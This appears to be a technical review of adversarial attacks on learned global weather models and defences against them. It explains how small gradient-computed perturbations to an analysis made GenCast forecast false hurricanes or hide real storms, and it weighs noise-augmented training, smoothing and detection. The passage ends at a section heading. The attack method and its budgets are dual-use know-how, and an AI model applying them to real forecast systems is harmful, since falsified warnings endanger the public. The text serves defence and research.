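# Defending learned weather models against manipulated initial conditions: adversarial training, noise augmentation and input-anomaly detection

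## How learned weather models take in the state of the atmosphere, and how that input can be attacked

A learned weather model is a neural network that forecasts the weather from patterns in past data instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. It starts from a gridded estimate of the present atmosphere and, within minutes, forecasts about the next ten days. The best of these models now match or beat the physics-based systems that weather services have refined for decades. But like neural networks in general, they are vulnerable to very small, carefully computed changes to their input. An attacker who can alter the starting estimate in this way can make the model predict a false storm or miss a real one. Proposed defences harden the model during training, screen or clean its input, or check its output against other forecasts. Researchers have tested hardly any of these defences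 on a global weather model, so judging them requires knowing where the input comes from and what an attacker can do to it.

### From observations to a forecast

Every forecast begins with measurements. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the leading global forecasting systems, receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to that system after quality control, according to *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu, English and colleagues, 2026). Most come from about 90 satellite instruments, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys.

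These measurements lie scattered in space and time, while a forecast model needs a value at every point of a grid. Data assimilation fills the gap by combining the observations with a short earlier forecast. ECMWF does this with a method called 4D-Var (four-dimensional variational data assimilation), as ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains. In its textbook form, 4D-Var searches for the atmospheric state x that gives the smallest value of

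J(x) = (x − b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − b) + (y − H(x))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − H(x))

where b is the short forecast, y the observations, and H(x) the readings that the instruments would have given if x were the true state. B and R contain the expected errors of the short forecast and of the observations, so the less reliable source gets less weight. The state that wins is the analysis, the best available estimate of the current atmosphere. Meteorologists call the error of b the background error. It sets the scale of ordinary uncertainty in the analysis, and an attacker can hide beneath it.

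The analysis then serves as the initial condition of the forecast. GraphCast and GenCast, both from Google DeepMind, take two consecutive states of the atmosphere as input and predict the next one, six hours ahead for GraphCast and twelve for GenCast. To get further ahead, the forecaster repeatedly feeds the model's output back in as its next input, producing a long forecast called a rollout. No new observations enter during the rollout, so nothing corrects an error in the analysis as it carries through every later step.

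Training data also come from data assimilation. ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, is an hourly record of the global atmosphere that one assimilation system produced from decades of archived observations. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) reports that the operational version of GraphCast was trained first on ERA5 for 1979–2017 and then on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016–2021, on a quarter-degree grid with 13 pressure levels. Such training exposes a model to the ordinary errors of analyses, but not to errors that somebody designed.

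### Single forecasts, ensembles and scores

GraphCast and the original version of AIFS, ECMWF's learned system, are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same forecast. GenCast is a diffusion model. It produces each new state by starting from random noise and removing the noise in 40 steps, guided by the two latest states. Different starting noise gives a different forecast. A set of such forecasts for the same time is called an ensemble, and forecasters use the disagreement among its members, called the ensemble spread, to judge how uncertain the outcome is.

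Studies of forecast skill often use two scores, and lower is better for both. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to a whole ensemble. For an outcome y and members x₁, x₂ and so on, it equals the average of |xᵢ − y| minus half the average of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of members. An ensemble scores better when its members are close to the outcome and its spread matches its actual errors. Evaluators usually average these scores over the globe and over many dates, so a model can do well on either and still fail completely for one city on one day, as a targeted attacker would want.

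### What an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, computed to push the forecast towards an outcome that the attacker chose. Finding one is an optimisation problem with a constraint. Write Xₜ and Xₜ₋₁ for the two input states, f for the model run out to the target time, and A for a number that gets smaller as the forecast approaches the attacker's goal. The attacker looks for changes δₜ and δₜ₋₁ that

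minimise A( f(Xₜ + δₜ, Xₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁) )

while keeping the changes within a perturbation budget, for instance a mean of zero and a standard deviation of at most ε for every weather variable. To invent a gale over London, A could be the negative of the lowest wind speed that the model predicts anywhere in a box around the city. To hide a flood, A could be the total rain in the threatened region.

An attacker can calculate which changes to make to the input instead of trying them at random, which would be hopeless with millions of values. A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, each with a known derivative, so software can work backwards through the chain to compute how the output depends on every weight and input value. Developers use this method to train the model, adjusting the weights to reduce the error. An attacker uses it to adjust the input weather data while keeping the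 weights fixed. One backward pass gives the direction in which to nudge each input value.

The nudges can be so small because their effects add up across millions of input values. To a first approximation, the change in the forecast is the sum of all the nudges, each multiplied by the model's sensitivity at that point. Random nudges mostly cancel in this sum, while nudges matched to the sensitivities all push the forecast in the same direction. With n input values, matched nudges can have up to √n times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. For an input of two states with five million values each, this factor is about 3,000. A model that is robust to random noise can therefore still be vulnerable to computed nudges no larger than the noise.

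In *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper written by the technology company Eviden and published by ECMWF, Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) argue that physics-based models are harder to attack in this way. They consider it computationally impractical to find such perturbations for a traditional model. That is probably too strong, because 4D-Var needs derivatives of a physical forecast model and ECMWF maintains code that supplies them. Still, those derivatives are simplified, cumbersome and valid only over short periods, whereas standard neural-network software computes the derivatives of a published network automatically.

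### The reference attack on GenCast

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) give the most thorough demonstration so far of such an attack in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. They attacked GenCast, a real global weather model, but used a version with a grid spacing of one degree instead of the full model's quarter of a degree. At one degree, a single state has 65,160 grid points and over five million values.

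They picked 100 cities at random from the thousand most populous urban centres and assigned each a random date in 2022. For each city, they tried to raise the forecast of wind, temperature and 12-hour rainfall by altering the input from two days earlier, four model steps before the target time. They measured the result by the median of a five-member ensemble. They counted an induced deviation as extreme if it exceeded the 99th percentile of the largest yearly departures from the seasonal norm in ERA5, averaged over the globe. Each variable therefore had a single threshold for all cities.

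In the experiments, the attack may change values across the entire grid, but the size of the changes is limited. For each variable, the standard deviation of the change may not exceed 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. If that standard deviation were 1 K, the limit would be 0.0025 K. This differs from the paper's abstract, which describes changing less than 0.1% of the measurements and so suggests that the attack leaves nearly all values alone.

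GenCast gave way well inside this limit.

| Target | Noise needed for an extreme forecast, on average | Average change at the full 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C |
| Rainfall in 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm |

The wind figure is a 12-hour average and is comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. Attacks on cities far from the equator needed somewhat more noise than attacks on tropical ones, but on average they too stayed under the limit. Even an idealised statistical test, given the exact natural noise level, would have detected only about 3% of the perturbations for wind and temperature, and fewer for rain.

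For comparison, Imgrund and colleagues ran two older attacks on diffusion models, one from image generation and one from robot control. Neither reached the extreme threshold for wind or rain within the budget, and only one did for temperature. Much of the difference came from how the attacks handled GenCast's 40 denoising steps, which are too many to differentiate through directly. When the researchers replaced their own approximation with a simpler one, the induced change in rainfall fell to about a third of its previous size. A defender who tested GenCast with only the older attacks would have concluded that it was fairly safe.

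The attack also hid real events in the three historical cases tested. Cyclone Amphan struck Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020, and GenCast correctly predicts its heavy rain when given the true analysis. A perturbation of at most 0.25%, applied two and a half days before the peak, removes the rain in the target region from the forecast entirely. The intermediate forecast steps look like ordinary weather, with the storm raining out over the sea and weakening before it reaches land, so a forecaster would find little to object to. In the second case, the European heat wave of 2006, the attack overshot and produced forecast temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which might well have made a forecaster suspicious. In the third, it moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Because the three cases were hand-picked, they show that concealment is possible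 but not how often it succeeds.

Some of this sensitivity may be realistic, since the real atmosphere is also sensitive to small changes and a good model should reproduce that. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) distinguishes input changes that reflect physically plausible variations of the atmosphere from adversarial ones that exploit artefacts of the model. Imgrund and colleagues did not run their altered analyses through a physics-based model, which would have helped to tell the two apart.

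Other models share GenCast's weakness. The randomness in a diffusion model such as GenCast makes it harder to attack than a deterministic model. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) presents Cyc-Attack, which alters GraphCast's two input states to shift the predicted tracks of tropical cyclones, and *Forecasting Fails* (2025) describes WAAPO, a targeted attack on models of the FourCastNet type. Cyc-Attack does not always succeed. For some tracks, the attacker can specify a forecast that would produce the track, but there may be no permissible change to the input that makes GraphCast output that forecast.

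### How far the result carries

The attack on GenCast assumes a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. For now that assumption is realistic, because the developers of most leading weather models publish the weights. Withholding them would help, because an attacker who could only submit inputs and observe the forecasts would need at least a thousand or so attempts, which would take 500 days at one forecast every twelve hours. A patient attacker could instead train a substitute model on the system's published forecasts and attack that, but the resulting perturbation might not work on the real system.

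A more serious reservation is that Imgrund and colleagues altered the analysis itself, whereas a real attacker would control observations, such as those from one satellite, which data assimilation combines with other data to produce the analysis. They answer that the changes they allow are smaller than the influence of an average satellite. This addresses the size of the changes but not their pattern. The attack needs a particular pattern across the whole grid, and nobody has shown that false readings from one satellite would still produce it after 4D-Var had weighed them against all its other inputs.

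This protection may not last. ECMWF now runs a prototype called AI-DOP, which forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis. It processes the latest 30 hours of measurements in six-hour windows, and two versions run daily, at resolutions of roughly 100 and 30 km. An attacker with the weights of such a system could compute gradients with respect to the individual readings.

The experiments also test attacks on only one forecast from one starting time. Weather services issue a new forecast every few hours, and a city will not evacuate for a fabricated hurricane that disappears from the next one. The attacker would have to repeat the deception in each run, each time guessing at an analysis that does not exist yet. But each analysis builds on a forecast from the previous one, so an attacker might spread the manipulation over several days, using even smaller changes.

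Mahendran and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that such attacks had not occurred outside theoretical settings, and no public report of one against a working forecast service seems to have appeared by that autumn. The lack of reports is only modest reassurance, because the attacks are designed to escape notice. Tampering with the instruments is a more realistic prospect. In April 2026 the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint with the airport police over suspected interference with its equipment in Paris. Local meteorologists could not find a natural explanation for a temperature jump that coincided with bets on Polymarket, a betting site (Michigan Public, 2026). Online observers suspected a lighter or a hairdryer. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) adds that technicians had inspected the station before the complaint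 was filed. If the suspicion is right, the target was a single reading on which money depended, and no forecast model was involved. The case would still show that someone had a motive to tamper with a weather instrument and was able to reach one.

### Where a defence can act

A defender can step in at any link between the instrument and the published forecast.

| Point in the chain | Defence | What it does |
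|---|---|---|
| Observations | Access control, trusted sources | Keeps attackers away from instruments and data links |
| Before assimilation | Quality control | Rejects readings that clash with their neighbours or with the short forecast |
| Analysis | Out-of-distribution detector | Flags inputs unlike the training data |
| Analysis | Purification | Uses a denoiser or generative model to remove a perturbation |
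| Model training | Noise-augmented training | Accustoms the model to random errors in its input |
| Model training | Adversarial training | Trains the model on the perturbations that hurt it most |
| Forecast run | Randomized smoothing | Averages forecasts, or takes their median, over many noisy copies of the input |
| Finished forecast | Ensemble and cross-model checks | Compares the forecast with others for the same time |

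## Setting the target: what a robust forecast should do and how large an attack to plan for

Before choosing among these defences, a defender has to decide what the model should do when someone has altered its input. An image classifier should give the same label as before, because a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels still shows a cat. Two atmospheres that differ slightly today, however, will differ more next week, and a good weather model should reproduce that divergence.

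### What a robust forecast should do

Let f be the learned model run out to the target time, M the evolution of the real atmosphere over the same period, x the analysis and δ a small change to it. By the classifier's standard, f(x + δ) should stay close to f(x). The right aim for a forecast is

f(x + δ) ≈ M(x + δ)

The model should forecast what the atmosphere would do if x + δ were its true state. Its sensitivity to small changes is a fault only where it exceeds the atmosphere's. A model that ignored every small change would pass the robustness test used for classifiers, but it would fail on days when a small difference determines whether a storm forms.

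Meeting this aim would not make a forecast safe. An attacker changes the analysis and leaves the atmosphere alone, so if x was accurate, the weather that arrives is M(x). The forecast error then has two parts:

f(x + δ) − M(x) = [f(x + δ) − M(x + δ)] + [M(x + δ) − M(x)]

The left bracket is the model's error in forecasting from the altered state, which better training can reduce. The right bracket is the atmosphere's own response to the change. Even a perfect model would reproduce this response in full, because it forecasts from the state it is given. A defender can reduce this part only by keeping δ out of the input or by finding and removing it.

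To separate the two parts, a defender needs a stand-in for M, and the obvious choice is a physics-based model started from the same altered analysis. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera leave this test for future work and explain that it is awkward because a physics-based model needs a starting state whose variables balance one another. A perturbation that upsets the balance may die away during the forecast. If it died away in the physics-based model but GenCast turned it into a storm, that would be good evidence of a fault in GenCast.

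They did collect indirect evidence. They reran the GenCast attack on 219 cases of extreme rainfall from 2022, this time to remove the rain, and compared it with a gentler method of their own. In some of the cases they illustrate, the attack removed the rain from the target region without affecting neighbouring areas, whereas their own method pushed the rain into those areas, as one would expect physically. The attack's changes were also largest in the upper atmosphere, although this kind of rain forms mainly lower down. Both findings suggest an artefact of the model. When they fed perturbations computed for GenCast into GraphCast, the forecast rain decreased in cases from India and Brazil but not by enough in one from Japan. This result is harder to interpret. The atmosphere itself may be sensitive to those changes, or the two models may share a flaw from training on the same data.

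### Learned models and the butterfly effect

Learned models can also be less sensitive than the atmosphere. To meteorologists, the butterfly effect means both that weather is sensitive to its starting state and that smaller initial errors grow faster at first. Tiny errors multiply within hours in storms and areas of heavy rain, then spread to larger scales, so even near-perfect measurements could not extend forecasts much beyond two weeks.

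Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether Pangu-Weather, a deterministic learned model from Huawei, behaves this way. They perturbed ECMWF's analysis for 26 June 2021 with samples of its uncertainty, at full size and at a thousandth of that size. They then ran Pangu-Weather and ICON, a physics-based model, from the perturbed states. To measure how far the winds about nine kilometres up drifted apart, they used the variance of the two horizontal wind components across the ensemble, which behaves like an energy.

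With full-size errors, the two models roughly agreed. After three days, the differences in Pangu-Weather had about half the energy of those in ICON, mostly because they shrank during the first day. With tiny errors, the differences in ICON grew explosively, as expected, but those in Pangu-Weather grew only about threefold in three days. Their energy was then five orders of magnitude too low, which means the differences in wind speed were about 300 times too small.

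The result has held up for newer models. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the tiny-error experiment with six learned models, including GraphCast and GenCast, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast error growth. GraphCast came closest to ICON's growth rate, but the differences between its forecasts were scattered evenly like noise instead of clustering where it rained. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM lost their fast growth when run on CPUs instead of GPUs, so rounding errors had probably caused it. GenCast showed a weak acceleration that also looked like noise. Both studies rest on a single starting date, though the forecasts cover the whole globe. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026)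 cites work by Kim and colleagues on errors of ordinary size, which suggests that GenCast also underestimates error growth at very large and very small scales.

The likely cause is the training data. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that reanalyses leave out the small, fast motions in which tiny errors grow. They tested this on a simple mathematical system with slow and fast variables. Networks trained on only the slow variables forecast well but showed no butterfly effect, while networks trained on both showed something like it but forecast about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for different time steps, followed the same pattern. Its 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In its one-hour network, the growth of small errors was much closer to that in ICON, but forecasts were useful for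 only 2.0 days.

A defender therefore has little reason to restore the missing sensitivity, since doing so appears to reduce accuracy. But its absence doesn't protect the learned models, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues stress are still chaotic. Errors of any initial size grow exponentially in them, although tiny errors lack the extra burst of growth.

### How a model can be both too insensitive and too sensitive

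These results are compatible with the attack on GenCast, in which tiny changes produced hurricanes, because the attacker computed those changes instead of drawing them at random. The growth of a random error reflects the model's average sensitivity to all patterns of change, whereas an attacker searches for the pattern that the model amplifies most towards the chosen outcome.

A made-up example shows how much a model's sensitivity to random noise can differ from its sensitivity to an attack. Suppose the input has ten million independent patterns and the atmosphere doubles every one of them, while a learned model multiplies one by 1,000 and leaves the rest at their original size. In the model, random noise grows by the square root of the average squared amplification, which is √(1 + 1,000²/10,000,000), or about 1.05. The model therefore looks about half as sensitive as the atmosphere in a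 test with random noise, but it is 500 times as sensitive to an attacker who finds the exceptional pattern.

Selz and Craig tested the quarter-degree version of GenCast with samples of natural uncertainty, while Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck attacked the one-degree version with computed changes. Nobody has measured both responses in the same version with changes of the same size, though the experiment would be useful and need few resources. Until somebody does it, the claim that one weather model has both faults rests on combining separate studies.

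### Choosing the attacker

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, a claim that a weather model is robust has no definite meaning.

Testers can try to fabricate an extreme event at any place and date, but to test concealment they need real events, which are rare. The 219 rainfall cases are therefore useful for more than assessing physical realism. The attack cut the forecast rain in the target regions by 95% on average, and every grid point that had been above the threshold for extreme rain fell below it. This suggests that concealment does not depend on choosing a favourable storm. But the target time was only 12 hours after the altered state, and the success rate may be lower at the two and a half days used for Cyclone Amphan.

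In the same experiment, Ueyama and colleagues let the attack change only temperature and wind, not humidity, and it still removed the rain. A service that protected its humidity data especially well would therefore gain little against such an attacker.

It is prudent to assume a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model. Privately retraining a public model, so that outsiders have only a close relative of it, looks like a weak defense. Some perturbations built against GenCast also work on GraphCast, which has a different architecture and time step, so more of them will probably still work on a retrained version of the same model.

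How much of the globe an attacker can reach depends on the source of the data. Imgrund and colleagues justify allowing changes across the whole grid on the grounds that polar-orbiting satellites pass over every place about twice a day. The attack routes they list are sabotage by insiders, interference with transmissions, break-ins at ground stations and a state altering data from its own satellites. An attacker who controls only one country's weather stations could change far less, and a defender worried about that case should restrict δ to the region and variables concerned.

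Imgrund and colleagues propose that an attacker who cannot wait for the analysis could forecast it from earlier states. A cautious test still gives the attacker the exact analysis and covers several successive analyses.

The suspected tampering at a Paris airport is at the other extreme, since it would have required physical access to one thermometer but no knowledge of any model. The change was large and confined to one place, whereas the GenCast attack makes tiny changes everywhere. Quality control should catch an isolated false reading like this, so a forecast system is reasonably well protected against it, much more so than a market that pays out on that one thermometer's reading.

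### How small the GenCast perturbations were

The perturbation budget needs care because the GenCast study can be read in two ways. Imgrund and colleagues reason that about 100 satellites feed ECMWF's system, so the average satellite contributes roughly 1% of the total observation error. They limit "the increase in noise to just 0.25 %" of σ_b, the standard deviation of the background error.

Taken literally, the perturbation itself has a standard deviation of at most 0.0025σ_b. But the increase in noise could also mean the rise in the total once the perturbation joins the natural error. Independent errors add as squares, so if ε is the standard deviation of the perturbation, the total is √(σ_b² + ε²). For this to exceed σ_b by a fraction p,

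ε = σ_b √((1 + p)² − 1)

which for small p is about σ_b√(2p). A tiny rise in the total therefore allows a much larger perturbation.

| Figure in the study | Literal reading | Total-noise reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (upper bound for extreme rain) | 0.0005σ_b | 0.032σ_b |
| 0.08% (extreme wind or temperature) | 0.0008σ_b | 0.040σ_b |
| 0.25% (the limit) | 0.0025σ_b | 0.071σ_b |

At 0.08% the two readings differ by a factor of fifty. Where σ_b is 1 K, the attacker needs changes of about a thousandth of a degree on the literal reading and about a twenty-fifth of a degree on the other. Changing about three of the state's five million values by a full σ_b would give the same sum of squares as the literal reading, and changing about 8,000 would match the other.

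The published text supports both readings. It gives the maximum perturbation as ε ≤ 0.25%, which favours the literal reading. But it also labels the horizontal axis of the main results "Increase in noise" and, in the section on detection, adds the variances as above. When Ueyama and colleagues reran the attack, they set ε to 0.07 "in normalized units, following the original implementation", which matches the 0.071 in the table. They do not say what they normalised by, so the match is only suggestive.

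The detection results are a stronger clue. Imgrund and colleagues tested whether the altered analysis had more variance than natural error would explain. On the literal reading, no perturbation within the limit would shift the test statistic by more than about a hundredth of its standard deviation, even with five million values, so the test would flag all of them at close to its false-alarm rate. Yet the reported detection rates differ by a factor of fifteen between rain and wind. On the total-noise reading, the shifts would be up to 1.6 standard deviations for rain and about 2.5 for wind, which is enough to explain such a difference.

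The larger figures are therefore very probably right, and a defender should plan for perturbations of at least 0.04 to 0.07σ_b. A defence tested only at 0.0025σ_b could look excellent and still fail against the original attack. Imgrund and colleagues have published their code, so anyone who reruns the attack can check the value it uses.

Whichever reading is right, the budget also depends on how Imgrund and colleagues estimated σ_b. They compared GenCast's 12-hour forecasts with ERA5 and averaged over the globe. Real uncertainty is smaller than this average in well-observed regions such as Europe, so the same change stands out more there. An analysis should also be more accurate than the short forecast that went into it, so σ_b probably overstates the analysis's natural noise.

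The limit also applies to the standard deviation over the whole grid, not the change at any one point. With 65,160 grid points, an attacker could in principle concentrate the entire perturbation allowed for a variable at one point and change its value there by about 18σ_b on the total-noise reading. That would be conspicuous, but the limit permits it, so a defender should also cap the largest change at any single point.

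The 0.25% figure is also a choice rather than a natural boundary. It is a quarter of a satellite's supposed 1% share, reduced to leave a safety margin, and the 1% is an average rather than a measurement. A weather service could get a better estimate by altering the data from one satellite, rerunning data assimilation and recording how much the analysis changes. Until then, it makes sense to test a range of budgets up to σ_b and report the damage at each.

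Perturbations this small also complicate the comparison with M. Selz and Craig (2026) estimate that the butterfly effect takes over when initial uncertainty falls to about a tenth of today's level, and both readings appear to be below that. A physics-based model started from x + δ would therefore soon differ from one started from x, in ways that depend partly on chance. The fair comparison is between ensembles. If the learned model predicts a gale over London from the altered analysis and hardly any member of a physics-based ensemble does, the gale is probably an artefact.

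### When the model reads observations directly

The definition of robustness changes again for a system such as AI-DOP, ECMWF's prototype that forecasts from observations without an analysis. Its input is a collection of overlapping measurements, which can contradict one another. If one satellite shows a warm layer of air that balloons, aircraft and other satellites do not, no single atmosphere matches the input, and the system should discount that satellite. A robust forecast here should therefore stay nearly the same when somebody alters one source, as long as the remaining sources determine the true state. In this respect the problem is closer to image classification.

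4D-Var does this weighing explicitly, through its error estimates and the short forecast, whereas AI-DOP has to learn it from past data. According to ECMWF, the prototype uses only a subset of the available observations, including several satellite sounders, satellite winds, balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and weather stations. With fewer sources, there are fewer observations to check a false one against. In its November 2026 account of the real-time prototype, ECMWF lists quality control of incoming observations among the challenges.

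An attack budget for such a system should state which instruments the attacker controls and how far each reading may move relative to that instrument's normal error. A standard deviation over a grid no longer describes what an attacker can do. The instrument-based budget is more realistic because it refers to things people can tamper with, and it covers both a doctored thermometer and a compromised satellite.

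More frequent forecasts would help both attackers and defenders. AI-DOP's observation feed refreshes every ten minutes, and ECMWF sees no fundamental obstacle to hourly or half-hourly forecasts. Half-hourly forecasts would let an attacker without the weights make a thousand attempts in about three weeks instead of 500 days, although the weather would change between attempts. The defender would get new forecasts to compare more often.

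The prototype's input goes back only 30 hours, so a false reading also drops out after little more than a day. In a conventional system, the effect of a false reading can persist through the short forecast that feeds each new analysis. These points are inferred from the design. No published study seems to have tested an attack on AI-DOP, so how well it discounts a false source is still unknown.

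## Training with random noise, and averaging forecasts over noisy inputs

A defender can add random noise to a weather model's input during training, so that the model learns to forecast from imperfect analyses. The defender can also add noise at forecast time, by running the model from many noisy copies of the analysis and taking the average or median of the results. Both methods are simple and work with any architecture. Researchers have measured how existing weather models respond to random noise, but the evidence on how these defences perform under attack comes from small time-series models, trajectory prediction and object detection in images. For global weather models, performance under attack has to be estimated by calculation, and most of the estimates are discouraging.

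### How noise-augmented training works

Ordinary training gives the model a past analysis as input and the analysis that followed as the target. Noise-augmented training changes only the input. For each weather variable v, the model receives

xᵥ + s σᵥ ξ

instead of xᵥ. Here σᵥ is a standard deviation for that variable, s sets the strength of the noise, and ξ is a new random field for every training example, with a mean of zero and a variance of one. The factor σᵥ is needed because the variables have different units. An error of one unit is trivial for pressure in pascals but absurd for humidity in kilograms of water per kilogram of air. The target stays clean, so the model has to learn to forecast and to ignore the noise at the same time.

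Developers can set σᵥ to the climatological standard deviation, which measures how much the weather varies, or to σ_b, the standard deviation of the background error. The second is much smaller and is the natural choice for security, because the perturbation budget is also measured in units of σ_b.

The noise can be white (independent at every grid point) or spatially correlated, so that neighbouring points shift together. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, apply the formula above with two kinds of correlated noise. One is a Gaussian random field on the sphere, and the other is Perlin noise, which interpolates between random values on a lattice. Correlated noise looks more like a real analysis error, because white noise spreads its energy evenly over all patterns, including fine-grained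 ones that real errors rarely contain. An attacker may use those fine-grained patterns, so a mixture of white and correlated noise makes sense for security.

Developers can score the model on the next step alone or on a rollout of several steps. Scoring a rollout also penalises noise that grows later. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, note that losses over several steps need too much memory for large models, so some developers compute gradients through the final step only. If a model takes two input states, as GraphCast does, each state should get its own noise. Identical noise would cancel out in the difference between the states, which shows how the weather is changing and which an attacker can alter.

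In training, GenCast learns to remove noise from the state it is predicting. No noise is added to the two earlier states it takes as input, so this does not teach it to tolerate errors in them.

### What small noise does to a model

In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995), Christopher Bishop showed that a little input noise acts like a penalty on the model's gradient. Suppose every input value gets independent noise ε with variance σ². For a model f and a target y, the squared error, averaged over the noise, is approximately

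‖f(x) − y‖² + σ² Σᵢⱼ (∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ)²

The first term is the ordinary error. The second adds up the squared sensitivities of every output to every input, so training favours a model with smaller sensitivities. The full expansion also contains a term with second derivatives, but Bishop showed that this term is zero, to this order, once the forecasts match the average outcome.

A linear model shows which sensitivities shrink. If a pattern in the input naturally varies with variance S, training with white noise multiplies the model's best response to it by

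S / (S + σ²)

A pattern that varies a hundred times as much as the noise keeps 99% of its influence, while one that varies a hundredth as much keeps about 1%.

The best argument for noise-augmented training is that it supplies examples missing from past weather. Some patterns hardly vary in the historical record, so ordinary training leaves the model's response to them almost unconstrained, and an attacker can exploit that response. Training with noise teaches the model to discount weak patterns, but this includes real ones, such as the first signs of a storm. A robust forecast should respond to small changes as the atmosphere does, whereas noise-augmented training weakens the model's response even to changes that would affect the atmosphere.

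The penalty is also weak against the vulnerability that attacks exploit, as a rough calculation from the GenCast attack shows. At the full budget, the attack raised the forecast wind by 30.7 m/s on average. On the more likely reading of that budget, each of about ten million input values changed by 0.071σ_b, so the perturbation's total length was 0.071 × √10,000,000, or about 225σ_b. If GenCast responded linearly and the attack was close to the best possible one, random noise as large as σ_b would typically move the same wind forecast by only 30.7/225, or about 0.14 m/s. For an ordinary forecast error of 1 m/s, this would add about 0.02 to a squared error of 1, so the vulnerability that produces a false hurricane would account for only about 2% of the training error. Training may still remove the vulnerability despite this small penalty, because losing a sensitivity with no forecasting value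 would not make forecasts worse.

### Noise for stability and for ensemble spread

Weather modellers already use noise for two other purposes, but success at either is poor evidence that a model can resist an attack. One is to stabilise long rollouts. A model's small errors can carry it away from the states it trained on, until the forecast blurs or its values grow without limit. As remedies, Lehmann and colleagues list noise injected during the rollout, diffusion models that clean up each prediction, and a direct penalty on the model's derivatives. That penalty resembles the one in Bishop's analysis, so it could also serve as a security measure. But developers who want stability choose noise that imitates the model's own errors rather than the changes an attacker would make to the input.

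The other purpose is to create an ensemble from a deterministic model. Almeida and colleagues made 50 perturbed copies of the initial condition and ran FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO (Spherical Fourier Neural Operator) from them. They set s to 0.35 for the Gaussian field and 0.0875 for Perlin noise, both relative to the climatological standard deviation. These simple perturbations gave about as realistic a spread and about as much probabilistic skill as two methods that search for fast-growing patterns. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of perturbation. Forecasters who use noise this way want it to change the forecast, which is the opposite of what a defender wants.

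### Tests of weather models with random noise

Two studies have added random noise to the initial conditions of existing weather models to test their robustness. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNetv2, a deterministic model from Nvidia, on Hurricane Florence, which struck the United States in September 2018. They started from the ERA5 state for 13 September and added white Gaussian noise to all 73 variables, with a standard deviation between 0 and 50% of each variable's own standard deviation. At each noise level, they ran 30 forecasts of 84 hours and tracked the storm by its lowest sea-level pressure.

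With up to 10% noise, the predicted track was about as accurate as without noise. It became less accurate from 20% upwards, but even at 50% the predicted storm moved in roughly the right direction. The forecasts made the storm too weak with or without noise. When the researchers replaced the initial state with pure random numbers, most of the variables they examined still turned into smooth, plausible weather maps within 84 hours. The exceptions were surface pressure, which kept much of the randomness, and relative humidity, which kept impossible negative values.

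Noise with a non-zero mean, by contrast, made forecasts nonsensical within a few steps, perhaps because the model standardises its input with fixed averages. This was a harsh test, because even the smallest offset was 2% of a variable's mean, which for sea-level pressure is about 20 hPa everywhere on Earth. The GenCast attack keeps the mean of its changes at zero, so a check on the mean would not catch it.

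Lehmann and colleagues compared several models under much stronger noise. They added white noise with each variable's full standard deviation and compared the resulting rollout with a clean one.

| Model | Response to noise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Aurora, SFNO | Removed the noise and produced realistic weather |
| Pangu-Weather | Reduced the noise but settled into unrealistic fields |
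| GraphCast | Severely disturbed, with an error that soon grew exponentially |
| AIFS | Severely disturbed, with mixed behaviour across variables |
| DLESyM | Rapidly amplified the noise, although its long rollouts are stable |

SFNO's success fits the Florence results, since FourCastNetv2 has the same architecture. But the ranking depends on the amount of noise. With noise of ten standard deviations, SFNO's error grew rapidly, while the errors of Aurora and AIFS levelled off. Aurora recovered realistic weather when Lehmann and colleagues started it from a picture of a cat.

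A model can remove noise from its input and still produce the wrong forecast. In the models that coped with the noise, the difference between the noisy and clean rollouts first shrank as the model removed the noise, then grew again within ten days as the two drifted towards different weather. Lehmann and colleagues were studying whether rollouts remain realistic, and in these models they did. A defender also needs the forecast to be accurate, because an attacker wants one that is realistic but false.

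The same experiments showed that two inputs deserve their own protection. Aurora's forecasts broke down when the researchers corrupted its fixed maps of land, soil and terrain. When they gave Aurora and AIFS a January atmosphere labelled as 1 June, both models' forecasts shifted to June weather within days. A weather service can protect these inputs completely, because it knows the correct date and the maps never change.

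### Why passing these tests does not show adversarial robustness

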